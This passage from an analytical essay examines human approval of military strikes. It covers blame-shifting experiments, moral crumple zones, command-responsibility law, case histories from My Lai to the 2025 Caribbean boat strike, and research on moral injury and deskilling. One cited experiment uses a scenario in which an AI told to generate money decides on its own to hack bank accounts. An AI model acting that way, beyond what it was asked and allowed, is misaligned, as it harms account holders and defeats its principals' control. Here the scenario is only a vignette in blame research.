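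Senior approval also had drawbacks that a count of bombing deaths leaves out. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the defence analyst Benjamin Lambeth argues that a slow start made the war against ISIS last at least two years longer than necessary. During those years, civilians remained under ISIS rule. But Lambeth blames a vague strategy as well as strict approval, and he does not estimate how many people a faster campaign would have saved or killed.

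Senior approvers probably refused some lawful strikes. Early in the war, planners identified seven buildings that ISIS used as headquarters in Raqqa. An officer involved told Military Times that the buildings were legitimate military targets, but that commanders ruled them out because any strike would have killed or wounded bystanders. The Obama White House turned down strikes on ISIS cash and oil for similar reasons. In Afghanistan, a Ranger commander told Felter and Shapiro that his men's fear of getting their unit into trouble with senior leaders was a major reason they complied with the limits.

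An approver's concern about political backlash can protect more people than the law requires, but it is less dependable than a legal duty. It weakens when leaders decide that voters care more about winning, or when an unlawful strike is unlikely to become public.

More review did not reliably improve identification either. When the Times visited strike sites in Iraq and Syria, it found that misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far in advance as in those approved at short notice. In March 2017, commanders approved a strike on a building in Tabqa, Syria, although the file they had in front of them included a warning of "insufficient" evidence that only ISIS used the building. It was one of four linked strikes that together killed at least 10 civilians.

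Lewis suspects that elaborate approval procedures can encourage risk. He told the Times that the military used its precise weapons to attack in city streets where it would once have held back, rather than to make the same attacks safer. He thinks the approval system may give such attacks legal and moral cover. That would put m above 1, because people would propose more dangerous strikes, trusting the process to make them acceptable.

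None of these records shows how many killings were unlawful. The Times obtained 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible and noted a possible breach of the rules of engagement in only one. Nearly all the deaths may have been lawful accidents, or the assessors may rarely have looked for a crime. They interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two of the 1,311 cases.

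## Who is blamed after an unlawful killing

The criticism that an approval step lets commanders push blame downward depends partly on whether observers blame a commander less when someone else makes the final decision. In laboratory games, they usually do. The criticism fits real killings less well, because armed forces have often punished nobody, not even the approver.

### How much punishment delegation avoids

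Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave one of them, the "dictator", 20 points to divide. The dictator could give everyone five points or choose an unfair split that gave nine each to the dictator and a second player and one each to the other two, the receivers. The dictator could also hand the choice to the second player, who then had to choose. One of the receivers could then give up a point to deduct up to seven from the other players.

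| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the dictator | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Delegating cut the dictator's punishment by about 69 per cent, and avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating. When receivers could punish, 56 per cent of dictators delegated, compared with 17 per cent when nobody could. Even over ten rounds, receivers kept sparing dictators who delegated, and delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

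In another version, dictators could delegate only to a die, which had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. When it did, they lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when they chose the unfair split themselves. Delegating to a die therefore reduced their losses about half as much as delegating to a person did.

The results also give a rough estimate of m, the effect of an arrangement on what people propose. When receivers could punish but dictators could not delegate, 38 per cent of dictators chose the unfair split. When dictators could delegate, 72 per cent either chose it or delegated. If delegating counts as proposing an unfair split, m is about 1.9. This probably overstates m, since some dictators may have delegated in the hope of a fair result. But 12 of the 20 second players who received the choice picked the fair split, so 39 per cent of groups ended up with an unfair one,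 almost the same as without delegation. With fewer than 40 groups in each condition, the true effect on unfair outcomes could still be sizeable in either direction.

Delegation did more harm in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010). Over repeated rounds, principals either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Delegation probably did more harm here partly because principals could hire agents who suited them, whereas Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators had to take the second player they were given. This suggests that an approver can offset a rise in bad proposals if the commander doesn't choose the approver. A commander who does choose may be shielded from blame without being restrained.

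A strike request differs from both games because it shows what the commander wants. The dictators in Bartling and Fischbacher's game handed over the choice without revealing a preference, which may have made them look less guilty than a commander who asks for a particular strike.

Using a go-between can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. When there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson had announced it. The increase came from the way spokespersons delivered the news.

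### The moral crumple zone

The second player in Bartling and Fischbacher's game had real power, so punishing that player was reasonable. Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone is about people who are blamed without having such power. She developed it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) from several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. The operator may bear the blame "accidentally or intentionally", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in industry.

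The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how blame can fall on the people operating an automated system. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on Elish's analysis, the autopilot did not malfunction in any way that its certification process recognised, so only the pilots could officially have failed. A person who approves strikes using a thoroughly tested targeting system could end up in the same position, since the test certificate is evidence that the system was not at fault.

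*Unsafe at any AUC* also applies the idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona, where an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The example is imperfect because crash investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone and could probably have avoided the collision by watching the road. But people are bad at the dull job of watching a machine that rarely needs help, and the company had given that job to one person.

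Other economists later used a version of the delegation game to test more directly whether people blame someone who is powerless. The intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Receivers still punished the dictator less, and the intermediary more, than when the dictator had chosen directly. The extra punishment of the intermediary disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw. Receivers apparently blamed intermediaries for making a choice, even when no fair option was available.

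The person who takes the blame may not have felt in charge. In a drone simulation by Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026), overseers whose software let them select only one option felt less responsible for a crash than those who could select from several.

### How observers divide blame with a machine

How much blame a human approver takes seems to depend on how much of the work the machine did. For *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of the US public, varying how much a drone did on its own. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the human operator less as the drone's autonomy increased.

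Four experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seem to contradict this. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had done something harmful, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no sign of which member was at fault. In a study of 602 people, they assigned the human team member an average of 65.6 points of responsibility out of 100 for a serious harm when the other member was an AI system, and 51.4 when the other member was human. Participants who imagined being the team member also accepted more responsibility if their partner was an AI system, though in the first study the gap was only seven points.

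Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI system as less free to choose, which left the human as the one who could have questioned it. The two sets of results make different comparisons, so both can be true. People may blame an approver less as the machine takes over more of the work, but still more than if a human analyst had given the same bad advice. The bank studies involved no deaths and no chain of command, so they are weaker evidence about war than the drone surveys.

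*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports experiments in which observers blamed whichever party had violated a norm, whether it was a human or a machine. Blaming one party made them blame the other less. A commander can therefore gain from publicising an approver's mistake, even if nobody has examined the commander's own conduct.

Vague orders may also protect a commander from blame. In one set of conditions in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to generate money, and the second decided by itself to hack into bank accounts. Participants put more blame on the hacker, whether it was the human or the AI system. By this logic, a commander who only demands more targets would be blamed less than one who names an unlawful target.

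This evidence does not establish that blame always falls on subordinates. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one earlier study in which observers blamed automated drivers less than human drivers for car crashes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Judges with time and evidence can also place more blame on those who made a decision than on those who carried it out. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, an American judge assigned 67 per cent of the blame to BP, which had made the final decisions about the rig, 30 per cent to Transocean, which owned the rig, and 3 per cent to Halliburton, BP's contractor, according to *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020).

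### What the law requires before it blames a commander

A commander who orders an unlawful killing is guilty of ordering it, even if someone else approved it. Command responsibility covers crimes that a commander did not order, or that prosecutors cannot prove the commander ordered. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors must show that subordinates under the commander's effective control committed a crime. They must also show that the commander knew about it, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, stop or report it. Finally, they must show that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the subordinates properly.

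Whether a commander is convicted can depend on whether the law requires that he actually knew about the crimes. At the 1971 court-martial of Captain Medina, the company commander at My Lai, the military judge told the panel that it could convict him over his men's killings only if he actually knew about them and wrongfully failed to act. The panel acquitted him. Under a "should have known" test, prosecutors could have argued that a captain so close to hours of shooting, with no enemy firing back, had a duty to find out what was happening.

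Proving that a commander knew about his troops' crimes may still not be enough to convict him. In 2016, the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba for murders, rapes and pillaging by his troops. Its appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because they thought the trial judges had misjudged what he could reasonably have done from another country.

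### When the software was wrong

Software makes these cases harder because it can leave everyone honestly mistaken. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, imagines an armed drone that misidentifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle. Its operator, who must approve the strike, trusts the identification and does so. The operator neither meant to hit civilians nor knew that the targets were civilians, and the International Criminal Court would need proof of both to convict the operator of intentionally attacking civilians.

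This mistake has to be honest, but it doesn't have to be reasonable. An absurd belief might suggest that the operator is lying, but automation bias offers an innocent explanation for it. Some other courts accept recklessness, so they could convict an operator who suspected an error and fired anyway, but not one who trusted the machine so completely that no doubt arose. Only a crime of negligence would reliably cover that second operator, and the court's main targeting crimes require more than that.

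The operator's innocence can then protect the commander. Command responsibility normally needs a subordinate who committed a crime, and if the operator lacked a guilty mind, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The drone cannot count as the subordinate, since on the usual view a subordinate has to be a person. Coco discusses a minority argument that a forbidden act by a machine should be enough, but notes that courts have not adopted it.

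It is also unclear what a commander would need to know about the software to be criminally liable. Suppose tests show that it mislabels one target in ten. A commander who approves its use for a thousand strikes can be almost certain that some will hit the wrong people, but cannot say which. A prosecutor who charges the commander over one strike has to connect that general knowledge to a single death.

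Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a lesser offence based on negligence, or even strict liability, with lighter sentences. This might make approvers more careful, since people in experiments by Skitka and colleagues deferred less to automated aids when they expected to answer for their accuracy. But it would also make it easy to create a moral crumple zone. If the law made it easier to convict the approver but not the officer who set the pace of work, an army could meet every demand for accountability by letting its approvers be prosecuted.

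### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame for an unlawful killing, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. One of his examples is an aircraft that decides for its own reasons to bomb enemy soldiers who have surrendered. In his view, it would be unfair to blame the engineers or the commander for a choice they neither made nor controlled, and pointless to blame the machine, which cannot suffer punishment. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for wrongful killing.

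In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman replies that responsibility in war has never rested only with whoever does the killing. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old Iraqi girl near Mahmudiyah in 2006 and killed her parents and sister. Green had earlier written on a mental health form that he had no interests "other than killing Iraqis", and his superiors kept him in the field. Schieman argues that they share the blame because they had overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to kill only lawful targets. Commanders who send out a machine without good reason to trust it would be to blame in the same way.

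This reply works best when there were warning signs. If a well-tested weapon fails in a way no one could have foreseen, commanders have not been negligent, and it is hard to see what they are guilty of beyond taking a risk. Schieman also accepts that more sophisticated weapons would place a heavier burden of foresight on their users. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, agrees that the burden should stay with the people who decide when and how to use force, but adds that a commander who refuses to use AI that would spare civilians may also be doing wrong.

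Requiring human approval guarantees that a person made the last decision, but Coco's drone operator shows why this may not close the gap in court. An approver who could not have spotted the error is no more guilty than Sparrow's commander. The Australian Army Research Centre also describes a worry that soldiers who can blame a technical aid will take less care to prevent mistakes.

### Who was punished, and at what rank

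| Event | Criminal convictions | Other punishment |
|---|---|---|
| My Lai, 1968 | One lieutenant | The army demoted a major general |
| Abu Ghraib prison, Iraq, 2003–04 | Eleven soldiers, none above staff sergeant | The army demoted a brigadier general and fined a colonel |
| Kunduz hospital strike, 2015 | None | The military disciplined 16 people, including a general |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | None | None |

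Blame for the My Lai massacre fell on a junior officer rather than on the lowest-ranking soldiers. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant Calley of murdering at least 22 villagers and sentenced him to life, though he spent less than four years in custody, mostly under house arrest. No court convicted any of the enlisted men who had fired alongside him. The army charged 14 officers above him with covering up the massacre but tried only one, a colonel, whom the court acquitted.

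Abu Ghraib, where American guards abused and humiliated prisoners, fits the diffusion claim better. The longest sentence was ten years, for a low-ranking guard. The only officer to face a court-martial was a lieutenant colonel. The court acquitted him of mistreating prisoners, and a general later threw out his only conviction, for discussing the investigation against orders. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, was never tried, although he had approved harsh interrogation methods for Guantánamo Bay in 2002 and a Senate committee concluded in 2008 that this had contributed to the abuse of detainees in Iraq.

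The military punished people for the air strike at Kunduz but not for the one in Kabul. At Kunduz, where at least 42 people died, it found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. It decided that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital, and its penalties included reprimands and removal from command. In Kabul, an American drone killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children, after a strike team mistook him for a bomber. An Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no crime. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, agreed.

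In these four cases, courts convicted people who had hurt their victims at close range. Nobody who approved or carried out an air strike went to prison, whatever their rank. Coco's analysis would predict this, since the strikes were mistakes and the close-range violence was deliberate. But four famous cases are not a fair sample, and famous cases probably lead to more punishment than obscure ones.

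A wider count by the New Yorker, published in 2024, covers 781 possible war crimes by American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan that had been reported to the military. Investigators dismissed at least 65 per cent of them because they did not believe a crime had happened. In 151 cases they found reason to think that someone had committed a crime, broken the rules of engagement or used force without justification. Courts convicted 130 of the 572 alleged perpetrators in those cases, or 23 per cent. Fewer than one in five of the 572 received any confinement, and the median sentence was eight months. Commanders dealt with many of the others themselves, through reprimands, extra duties or loss of rank. An approver who becomes a scapegoat is therefore more likely to lose a career than to go to prison.

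### The second strike on a boat in the Caribbean

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs. The first strike left two survivors in the wreckage, and a later strike killed them, bringing the deaths to eleven. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war uses an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. Many lawyers also reject the administration's claim that it was in an armed conflict with drug traffickers. If they are right, the first strike was unlawful too.

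The dispute over who was responsible began in late November 2025, when the *Washington Post* reported that, before the operation, Defense Secretary Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone on board. According to its sources, Admiral Frank Bradley, who was in charge of the operation, ordered the second strike to comply with Hegseth's order. Hegseth denied giving such an order. The White House said he had authorised Bradley to carry out the strikes and that Bradley had acted lawfully. Hegseth said he had watched the first strike live but left before the second, and that Bradley had made the right decision.

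Bradley told members of Congress in closed briefings in December 2025 that he had received no order to kill everyone. After seeing the video, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, defended the strikes as lawful, while Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said the video showed the United States killing shipwrecked people. Also that month, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said he was ready to end its inquiry.

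Some Democrats accused Hegseth of passing the blame to Bradley, and the public statements did have that effect, even though they praised Bradley. But Bradley was a senior admiral with real power to refuse, which makes him a poor example of a moral crumple zone. If his own account is right, he made the decision and should answer for it. If the *Post*'s sources are right, he was an intermediary, and both men may be guilty, because Hegseth had no right to ask and Bradley had a duty to refuse. Everyone agrees that Bradley gave the final order. The dispute is over what Hegseth had said beforehand, and a record that begins with the approver's decision would not settle it.

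### Whether a named approver leaves a useful trail

Defenders of approval steps reply that a named approver at least gives investigators somewhere to start. After Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza in April 2024, for example, the Israeli military took only days to trace the decisions, dismiss a colonel and a major, and reprimand three commanders above them. Unusual circumstances helped the investigation, including foreign victims, marked cars and pressure from allied governments.

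A clear record of who ordered a strike does not always lead to a conviction, as a German case shows. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein had American jets bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz. The bombs killed perhaps 100 people, many of them civilians. Everyone knew Klein had given the order, and his exchanges with the pilots were recorded. He had obtained the aircraft by reporting that his troops were in contact with the enemy, which was untrue. Prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they accepted that he had believed only insurgents were at the site, and the army later made him a general. But two of his superiors, the former defence minister and the country's most senior military officer, lost their posts over how the ministry had handled information about the strike.

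Approval records rarely reveal a killing. A former soldier's letters to officials prompted the main investigation of My Lai, and a guard exposed the abuse at Abu Ghraib by handing over photographs. The military knew from the start who had approved the Kabul strike, yet the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted its mistake only after journalists had reconstructed the victim's last day from security camera footage and interviews.

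A signature shows who gave approval but not what that person knew, and most of these cases depended on what people knew. Coco suggests requiring operators to explain in full why they accepted a machine's recommendation. If the file also recorded what the approver saw, who objected and what the commander had asked for, investigators could tell an honest mistake from a reckless one and trace the decision up the chain of command as well as down. However, most of the people who would have to introduce such a record are commanders it could incriminate.

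## What taking part in killing does to those who approve it or carry it out

People who took part in an unlawful killing may condemn themselves, even if nobody else blames them. Psychologists study this as moral injury, which is lasting distress from committing, witnessing or failing to prevent acts that violate one's moral beliefs, or from betrayal by leaders. Supporters of human approval can cite moral injury as evidence that people in a hierarchy still feel responsible. Critics can reply that people feel this guilt only after they have let a strike happen.

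### From betrayal by leaders to one's own acts

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston for 20 years, introduced the term "moral injury" in the 1990s. *Moral Injury* (Shay, 2014) restates his definition, which requires that someone with legitimate authority betray what's right in a high-stakes situation. Shay drew the idea partly from Homer's *Iliad*, in which Agamemnon publicly humiliates Achilles, his best commander, by seizing his prize. Veterans whose leaders betrayed them often stop trusting anyone and come to expect harm and humiliation.

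*Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) considers how service members' own actions affect them. Its definition of moral injury covers perpetrating, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate deeply held moral beliefs. Someone who approves lethal force could meet this definition in any of these ways.

In their model, the injury starts when someone notices that an act conflicts with their moral code. A person who decides that the act revealed a permanent flaw in their character feels shame, expects rejection and avoids people who might have helped. Isolation then strengthens their belief that they are beyond forgiveness. Someone who attributes the act to the extreme demands of one moment in a war is more likely to recover.

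Someone who approved an unlawful strike may find it easier to live with if they believe anyone would have done the same under those orders. But Kelman thought authorisation weakens restraint by leading people to think this way, so the same belief might make the next unlawful strike easier to approve.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is mainly a response to danger. Litz and colleagues reviewed studies of Vietnam veterans in which exposure to atrocities was associated with intrusive memories and avoidance, but apparently not with the constant alertness that follows a threat to one's life. Shay disagrees when it comes to betrayal, because he has seen patients whose bodies reacted to it as they would to a physical attack.

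When treating PTSD, therapists often help people correct exaggerated beliefs, but Mattson, Peteet and Maguen (2026) warn that guilt after a morally injurious event may be an accurate judgement. An approver who cleared a strike without opening the file may be right to feel guilty.

### Measurement, diagnosis and prevalence

The Moral Injury Events Scale, the questionnaire researchers have used most, has a serious flaw. It asks whether people did, failed to do or witnessed something wrong and whether this troubled them, then adds the answers together, so a high total can mean that someone had many such experiences or that a few upset them badly. Litz (2025), in a critical review also called *Moral injury*, criticizes many studies for treating the total as a measure of injury anyway. Of 2,569 publications since 2009 with "moral injury" in their titles, Litz counts only 331 peer-reviewed studies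 with data.

Two newer questionnaires ask about symptoms that people connect with a particular event. An international group that included Litz based the Moral Injury Outcome Scale on about 150 interviews in five countries. Its 14 items are split evenly between shame and lost trust. The Moral Injury and Distress Scale has 18 symptom items, and a score of 27 or more suggests a probable moral injury. The cut-offs on both scales are partly arbitrary because clinicians have no agreed diagnosis to check them against.

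Moral injury is not a mental disorder in the DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. In September 2025, the association expanded the category "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem", according to Harvard University's *DSM recognizes moral injury, thanks to Human Flourishing Program research* (2025). That title slightly overstates the change. *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* (Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the category is a Z-code, which lets clinicians record a problem without diagnosing an illness, and that it can also cover moral dilemmas and milder distress.

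In *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans*, Litz, Walker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,002 veterans and estimated that 5.9 per cent had a moral injury. About 45 per cent had been through a potentially morally injurious event, though not necessarily during their service. In *Prevalence of moral injury in nationally representative samples of combat veterans*, Maguen, Griffin and Pietrzak put the rate at 6.5 per cent among combat veterans and 7.3 per cent among healthcare workers, so moral injury is not limited to war. A Swedish study, *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, found a much lower rate. Of 504 veterans who reported a morally challenging situation on deployment, only eight reached the study's cut-off for moral injury.

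Moral injury is also hard to separate from other conditions. Griffin, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, identified 33 people with severe symptoms of moral injury among veterans, healthcare workers and first responders. Only three had normal scores for both post-traumatic stress and depression.

### Killing and later symptoms

Studies of killing avoid some of these problems of definition because researchers ask soldiers what they did. *The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms* (Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues, 2010) used screening records from 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq. Forty per cent said they had killed in combat or had reason to believe that others had died because of their actions.

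Soldiers who kill usually see more combat than those who don't, so the researchers adjusted for whether soldiers had been wounded, seen dead bodies or watched someone being killed. They also adjusted for age, sex, education and other personal details. The table gives standardised coefficients, which put both influences on a common scale.

| Outcome | Killing | Other combat exposure |
|---|---|---|
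| PTSD symptoms | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Depression symptoms | 0.02 (could be chance) | 0.14 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Anger | 0.10 | 0.12 |

A coefficient of 0.07 means that soldiers who had killed scored slightly higher, by about a seventh of a standard deviation, than similar soldiers who had not. They also had 47 per cent higher odds of relationship problems (95 per cent confidence interval: 11 to 95 per cent). Three yes-or-no questions are a crude measure of combat, so heavier fighting could still explain part of these links.

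Among 1,200 Vietnam veterans, those who had killed had more PTSD, violent behaviour and trouble with daily life decades later, according to UCSF's *Killing in war associated with PTSD and behavioral and adjustment problems* (2009). In a sample of soldiers back from Iraq, PTSD and depression symptoms accounted statistically for the link between killing and suicidal thoughts, according to *Killing in combat, mental health symptoms, and suicidal ideation* (2011).

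Both an officer who had approved a fatal strike and the pilot who carried it out could truthfully answer yes to the question in the Iraq study. The figures therefore can't show whether approving a killing has the same effect as carrying it out.

In a 1992 study of Vietnam veterans, reviewed by Litz and colleagues, killing someone or failing to prevent a killing was more strongly linked to PTSD and suicide than more passive roles were. In the 2025 survey, only 14 per cent of veterans who had experienced a potentially morally injurious event named something they had done or failed to do as the worst part. Their odds of moral injury were nearly four times those of veterans who named something else, with an interval of about two to seven. But people who already feel ashamed may be more likely to remember their own part as the worst.

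### Drone crews and the analysts who guide them

Drone crews are safe from the people they attack, but they may watch a target for days and then stay to count the dead. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, studied 715 US Air Force drone personnel who had watched at least one traumatic event live. Of these, 44 (about 6 per cent) met the symptom criteria for PTSD.

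The risk rose with the number of incidents in which bystanders died. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019) adds that feeling shared responsibility for a bystander's death predicted symptoms. Working more than 50 hours a week did too, so exhaustion probably explains some of the strain.

Studies differ on whether distance protects drone crews from PTSD. In 2014, 4.3 per cent of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators had symptoms that met the older criteria for PTSD, while rates among troops returning from deployment ranged from 10 to 18 per cent. But *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a recent review, concludes that drone operators have at least as much PTSD as some combat troops. These studies cover different forces and use different criteria. PTSD scores may also miss guilt. Slides cleared for release by the US Air Force's research laboratory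 (AFRL, 2026) cite crews' exposure to graphic combat as a reason to study moral injury among them.

Intelligence analysts, who study the video and tell the crew what it shows, have received much less attention. One of them, Bennett Miller, told the New York Times in 2022 about a man in Afghanistan whom his team had followed for a week. The unit that wanted the strike had identified the man as a Taliban financier. After a crew killed him, Miller watched his family gather up the remains. A week later, the financier's name was back on the target list. Miller felt that he had killed somebody's father, although he had not fired the weapon himself.

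Distance may also make people more willing to kill. In experiments that Abraham Rutchick and colleagues published in 2017, volunteers believed they were using a machine to kill ladybirds, though no insects died. They tried to kill more when they operated the machine from another room over a video link than when they were in the room with it. Killing insects is very different from killing people, but the result agrees with Milgram's findings on distance.

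An approver who reads a written file is more remote from the killing than a drone pilot, and so probably feels less reluctance beforehand and less distress afterwards. Showing approvers live video might make them refuse more often, but it would also expose more of an army's own people to moral injury.

### Whether guilt shows that responsibility survives

Miller's guilt and the drone survey are both evidence against the strongest version of the diffusion claim, in which nobody in a chain of command feels responsible. The survey is especially strong evidence because its questions were about shared responsibility, which is supposed to be easier to bear.

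A weaker version of the claim that approval spreads the blame still holds. If one person in a chain of six suffers for years while the other five sleep well, responsibility has not vanished, but most of the chain may have offered little resistance. Even the one who suffered may have felt less responsible when the request arrived than they would have alone. The intermediaries Caspar studied felt partly responsible, which is consistent with both guilt and diffusion of responsibility.

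The drone survey also measured feelings and symptoms at the same time. People with symptoms may go back over a strike and come to see themselves as more responsible for it. Litz similarly notes that people's reports of traumatic events on questionnaires can change as their symptoms do.

A proper test of the claim would have to compare commanders, lawyers, analysts and crews involved in the same strikes. No published study seems to do this, or to measure moral injury specifically among people who approve strikes.

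### Whether expected guilt restrains people

Guilt can restrain an approver only if they expect it. Many soldiers don't expect it, according to Litz and colleagues, because training, comrades and the mission help them make sense of their actions at the time. Some begin to struggle only after they leave the armed forces and judge those actions by civilian standards, which is too late for guilt to affect an approval.

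Strong distress does not always stop people, even when they feel it at the time. Major Trapp wept at Józefów but went ahead with the massacre. Tricoche and colleagues linked feeling sorry with refusing, but the cadets they studied reported their feelings only after choosing.

Some research suggests that the prospect of guilt influences how people act. Litz and colleagues cite work in which guilt, unlike shame, went with less risky or illegal behaviour. This may be because guilt concerns a particular act, which a person can avoid or make up for, while shame concerns the whole self. In a 2006 study of games about trust, the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg reported that players tended to keep promises, consistent with a wish to avoid guilt about disappointing a partner. But when Tore Ellingsen and colleagues told players what their partners actually expected, in a 2010 study,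 those expectations made almost no difference to how generous the players were.

People may also recoil from the physical act of violence more than from its result. In 2012, Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked volunteers to carry out pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun into an experimenter's face. The volunteers knew nobody would get hurt, but carrying out the attacks caused a stronger bodily stress response than watching someone else do it. An approver who clicks a button would presumably feel little of this.

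None of these experiments involved a decision to kill. They suggest that expected guilt could prevent some unlawful approvals, but not how many.

Guilt is also a poor guide to what is unlawful. Shay describes an American sniper at Fallujah in Iraq who saw through his sights an enemy sniper with a baby strapped to his chest. The American believed that the rules allowed the shot and that he owed it to the Marines he was protecting, so he fired. Shay expects him to live with the memory for the rest of his life. An approver with the same feelings might refuse a lawful strike, while another might approve a reckless one without unease because the file looked complete.

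### When leaders leave subordinates with the guilt

Because Shay's account of moral injury emphasizes betrayal, it also applies to blame shifting. If a subordinate approves a strike on a superior's assurances, and the superior then describes it as the subordinate's decision, the situation meets all three parts of Shay's definition. A person in this moral crumple zone may therefore feel both guilt about the deaths and anger at the superior.

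In two nationally representative studies of American veterans that Litz discusses, 25.5 to 41.1 per cent reported a betrayal and 10.8 to 18.8 per cent reported a transgression of their own. The ranges are wide partly because the studies counted answers differently. The questionnaire covered betrayal by leaders, fellow service members and people outside the armed forces, so the betrayal figures are not about leaders alone.

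Betrayal and guilt may do different kinds of damage. *The National Health and Resilience in Veterans Study* reports that, after adjusting for the severity of combat, American combat veterans who reported their own transgressions were more likely to have current mental disorders and suicidal thoughts, while those who reported betrayal were more likely to have attempted suicide after deployment. Sowden, Hart and Bonanno also linked betrayal with distress in veterans leaving the service, though the effects were modest.

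None of this research compares subordinates whose leaders accepted blame with those whose leaders passed it down. The 2025 prevalence survey offers only a hint, in its data on rank. The lowest enlisted ranks made up 41 per cent of the veterans with moral injury and 26 per cent of those who had been through an injurious event without lasting distress, but this difference could have been due to chance.

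Betrayal could also weaken later approval steps. Shay writes that people who have lost trust may withdraw or deceive others to protect themselves. Miller said the same kind of mistake happened twice more and that his leaders did nothing about it. An analyst in that position might reasonably see no point in objecting to the next strike. People who have been betrayed may also become angry, and angry soldiers in Iraq were more likely to mistreat civilians.

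A refusal can hurt subordinates too. One of the Swedish veterans described preparing to rescue people at a police post under attack, but commanders and headquarters forbade it. A cautious approver may protect some people from harm but leave soldiers with the memory of abandoning others.

### Moral deskilling

According to the moral deskilling argument, people who approve killing may also gradually stop exercising moral judgement. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, starts from the idea that soldiers acquire military virtues, such as restraint, through repeated practice. If weapons choose whom to attack, soldiers lose that practice. They begin to treat the machine as an experienced comrade whose recommendations need no justification, and their own work shrinks to vetting and maintenance. Güneysu fears that, over the years, armed forces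 would keep the language of military ethics but little of its substance.

Güneysu thinks human control will usually come too late to prevent this. One of his examples is the American "signature strike", in which drones attacked groups of men whose identities might be unknown but whose behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorism. A pilot made the final decision and several other people could watch the video, but Güneysu judges the humanitarian results disastrous.

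The example shows that human review can fail, but not that anyone's judgement had weakened. The reviewers may have had poor information, or rules that let them attack people they could not identify. Güneysu argues from theory and cases, and does not measure anyone's moral judgement before and after they work with such systems.

The nearest evidence concerns other skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Spotting a growth is also a perceptual skill, and the ability to judge whether a strike would be wrong may not fade in the same way.

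Routine approval could erode judgement even without a machine. If one request in a thousand is unlawful, an approver practises saying yes 999 times for each time they should refuse. But regular work might also make them better at noticing weak evidence. An army could test this by giving the same approvers planted unlawful requests at the start of a posting and again a year later. If they caught fewer of these requests the second time, that would support the argument that routine approval erodes judgement, unless fatigue or fear of refusing explained the drop.

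### Whether it is fair to make someone carry the weight

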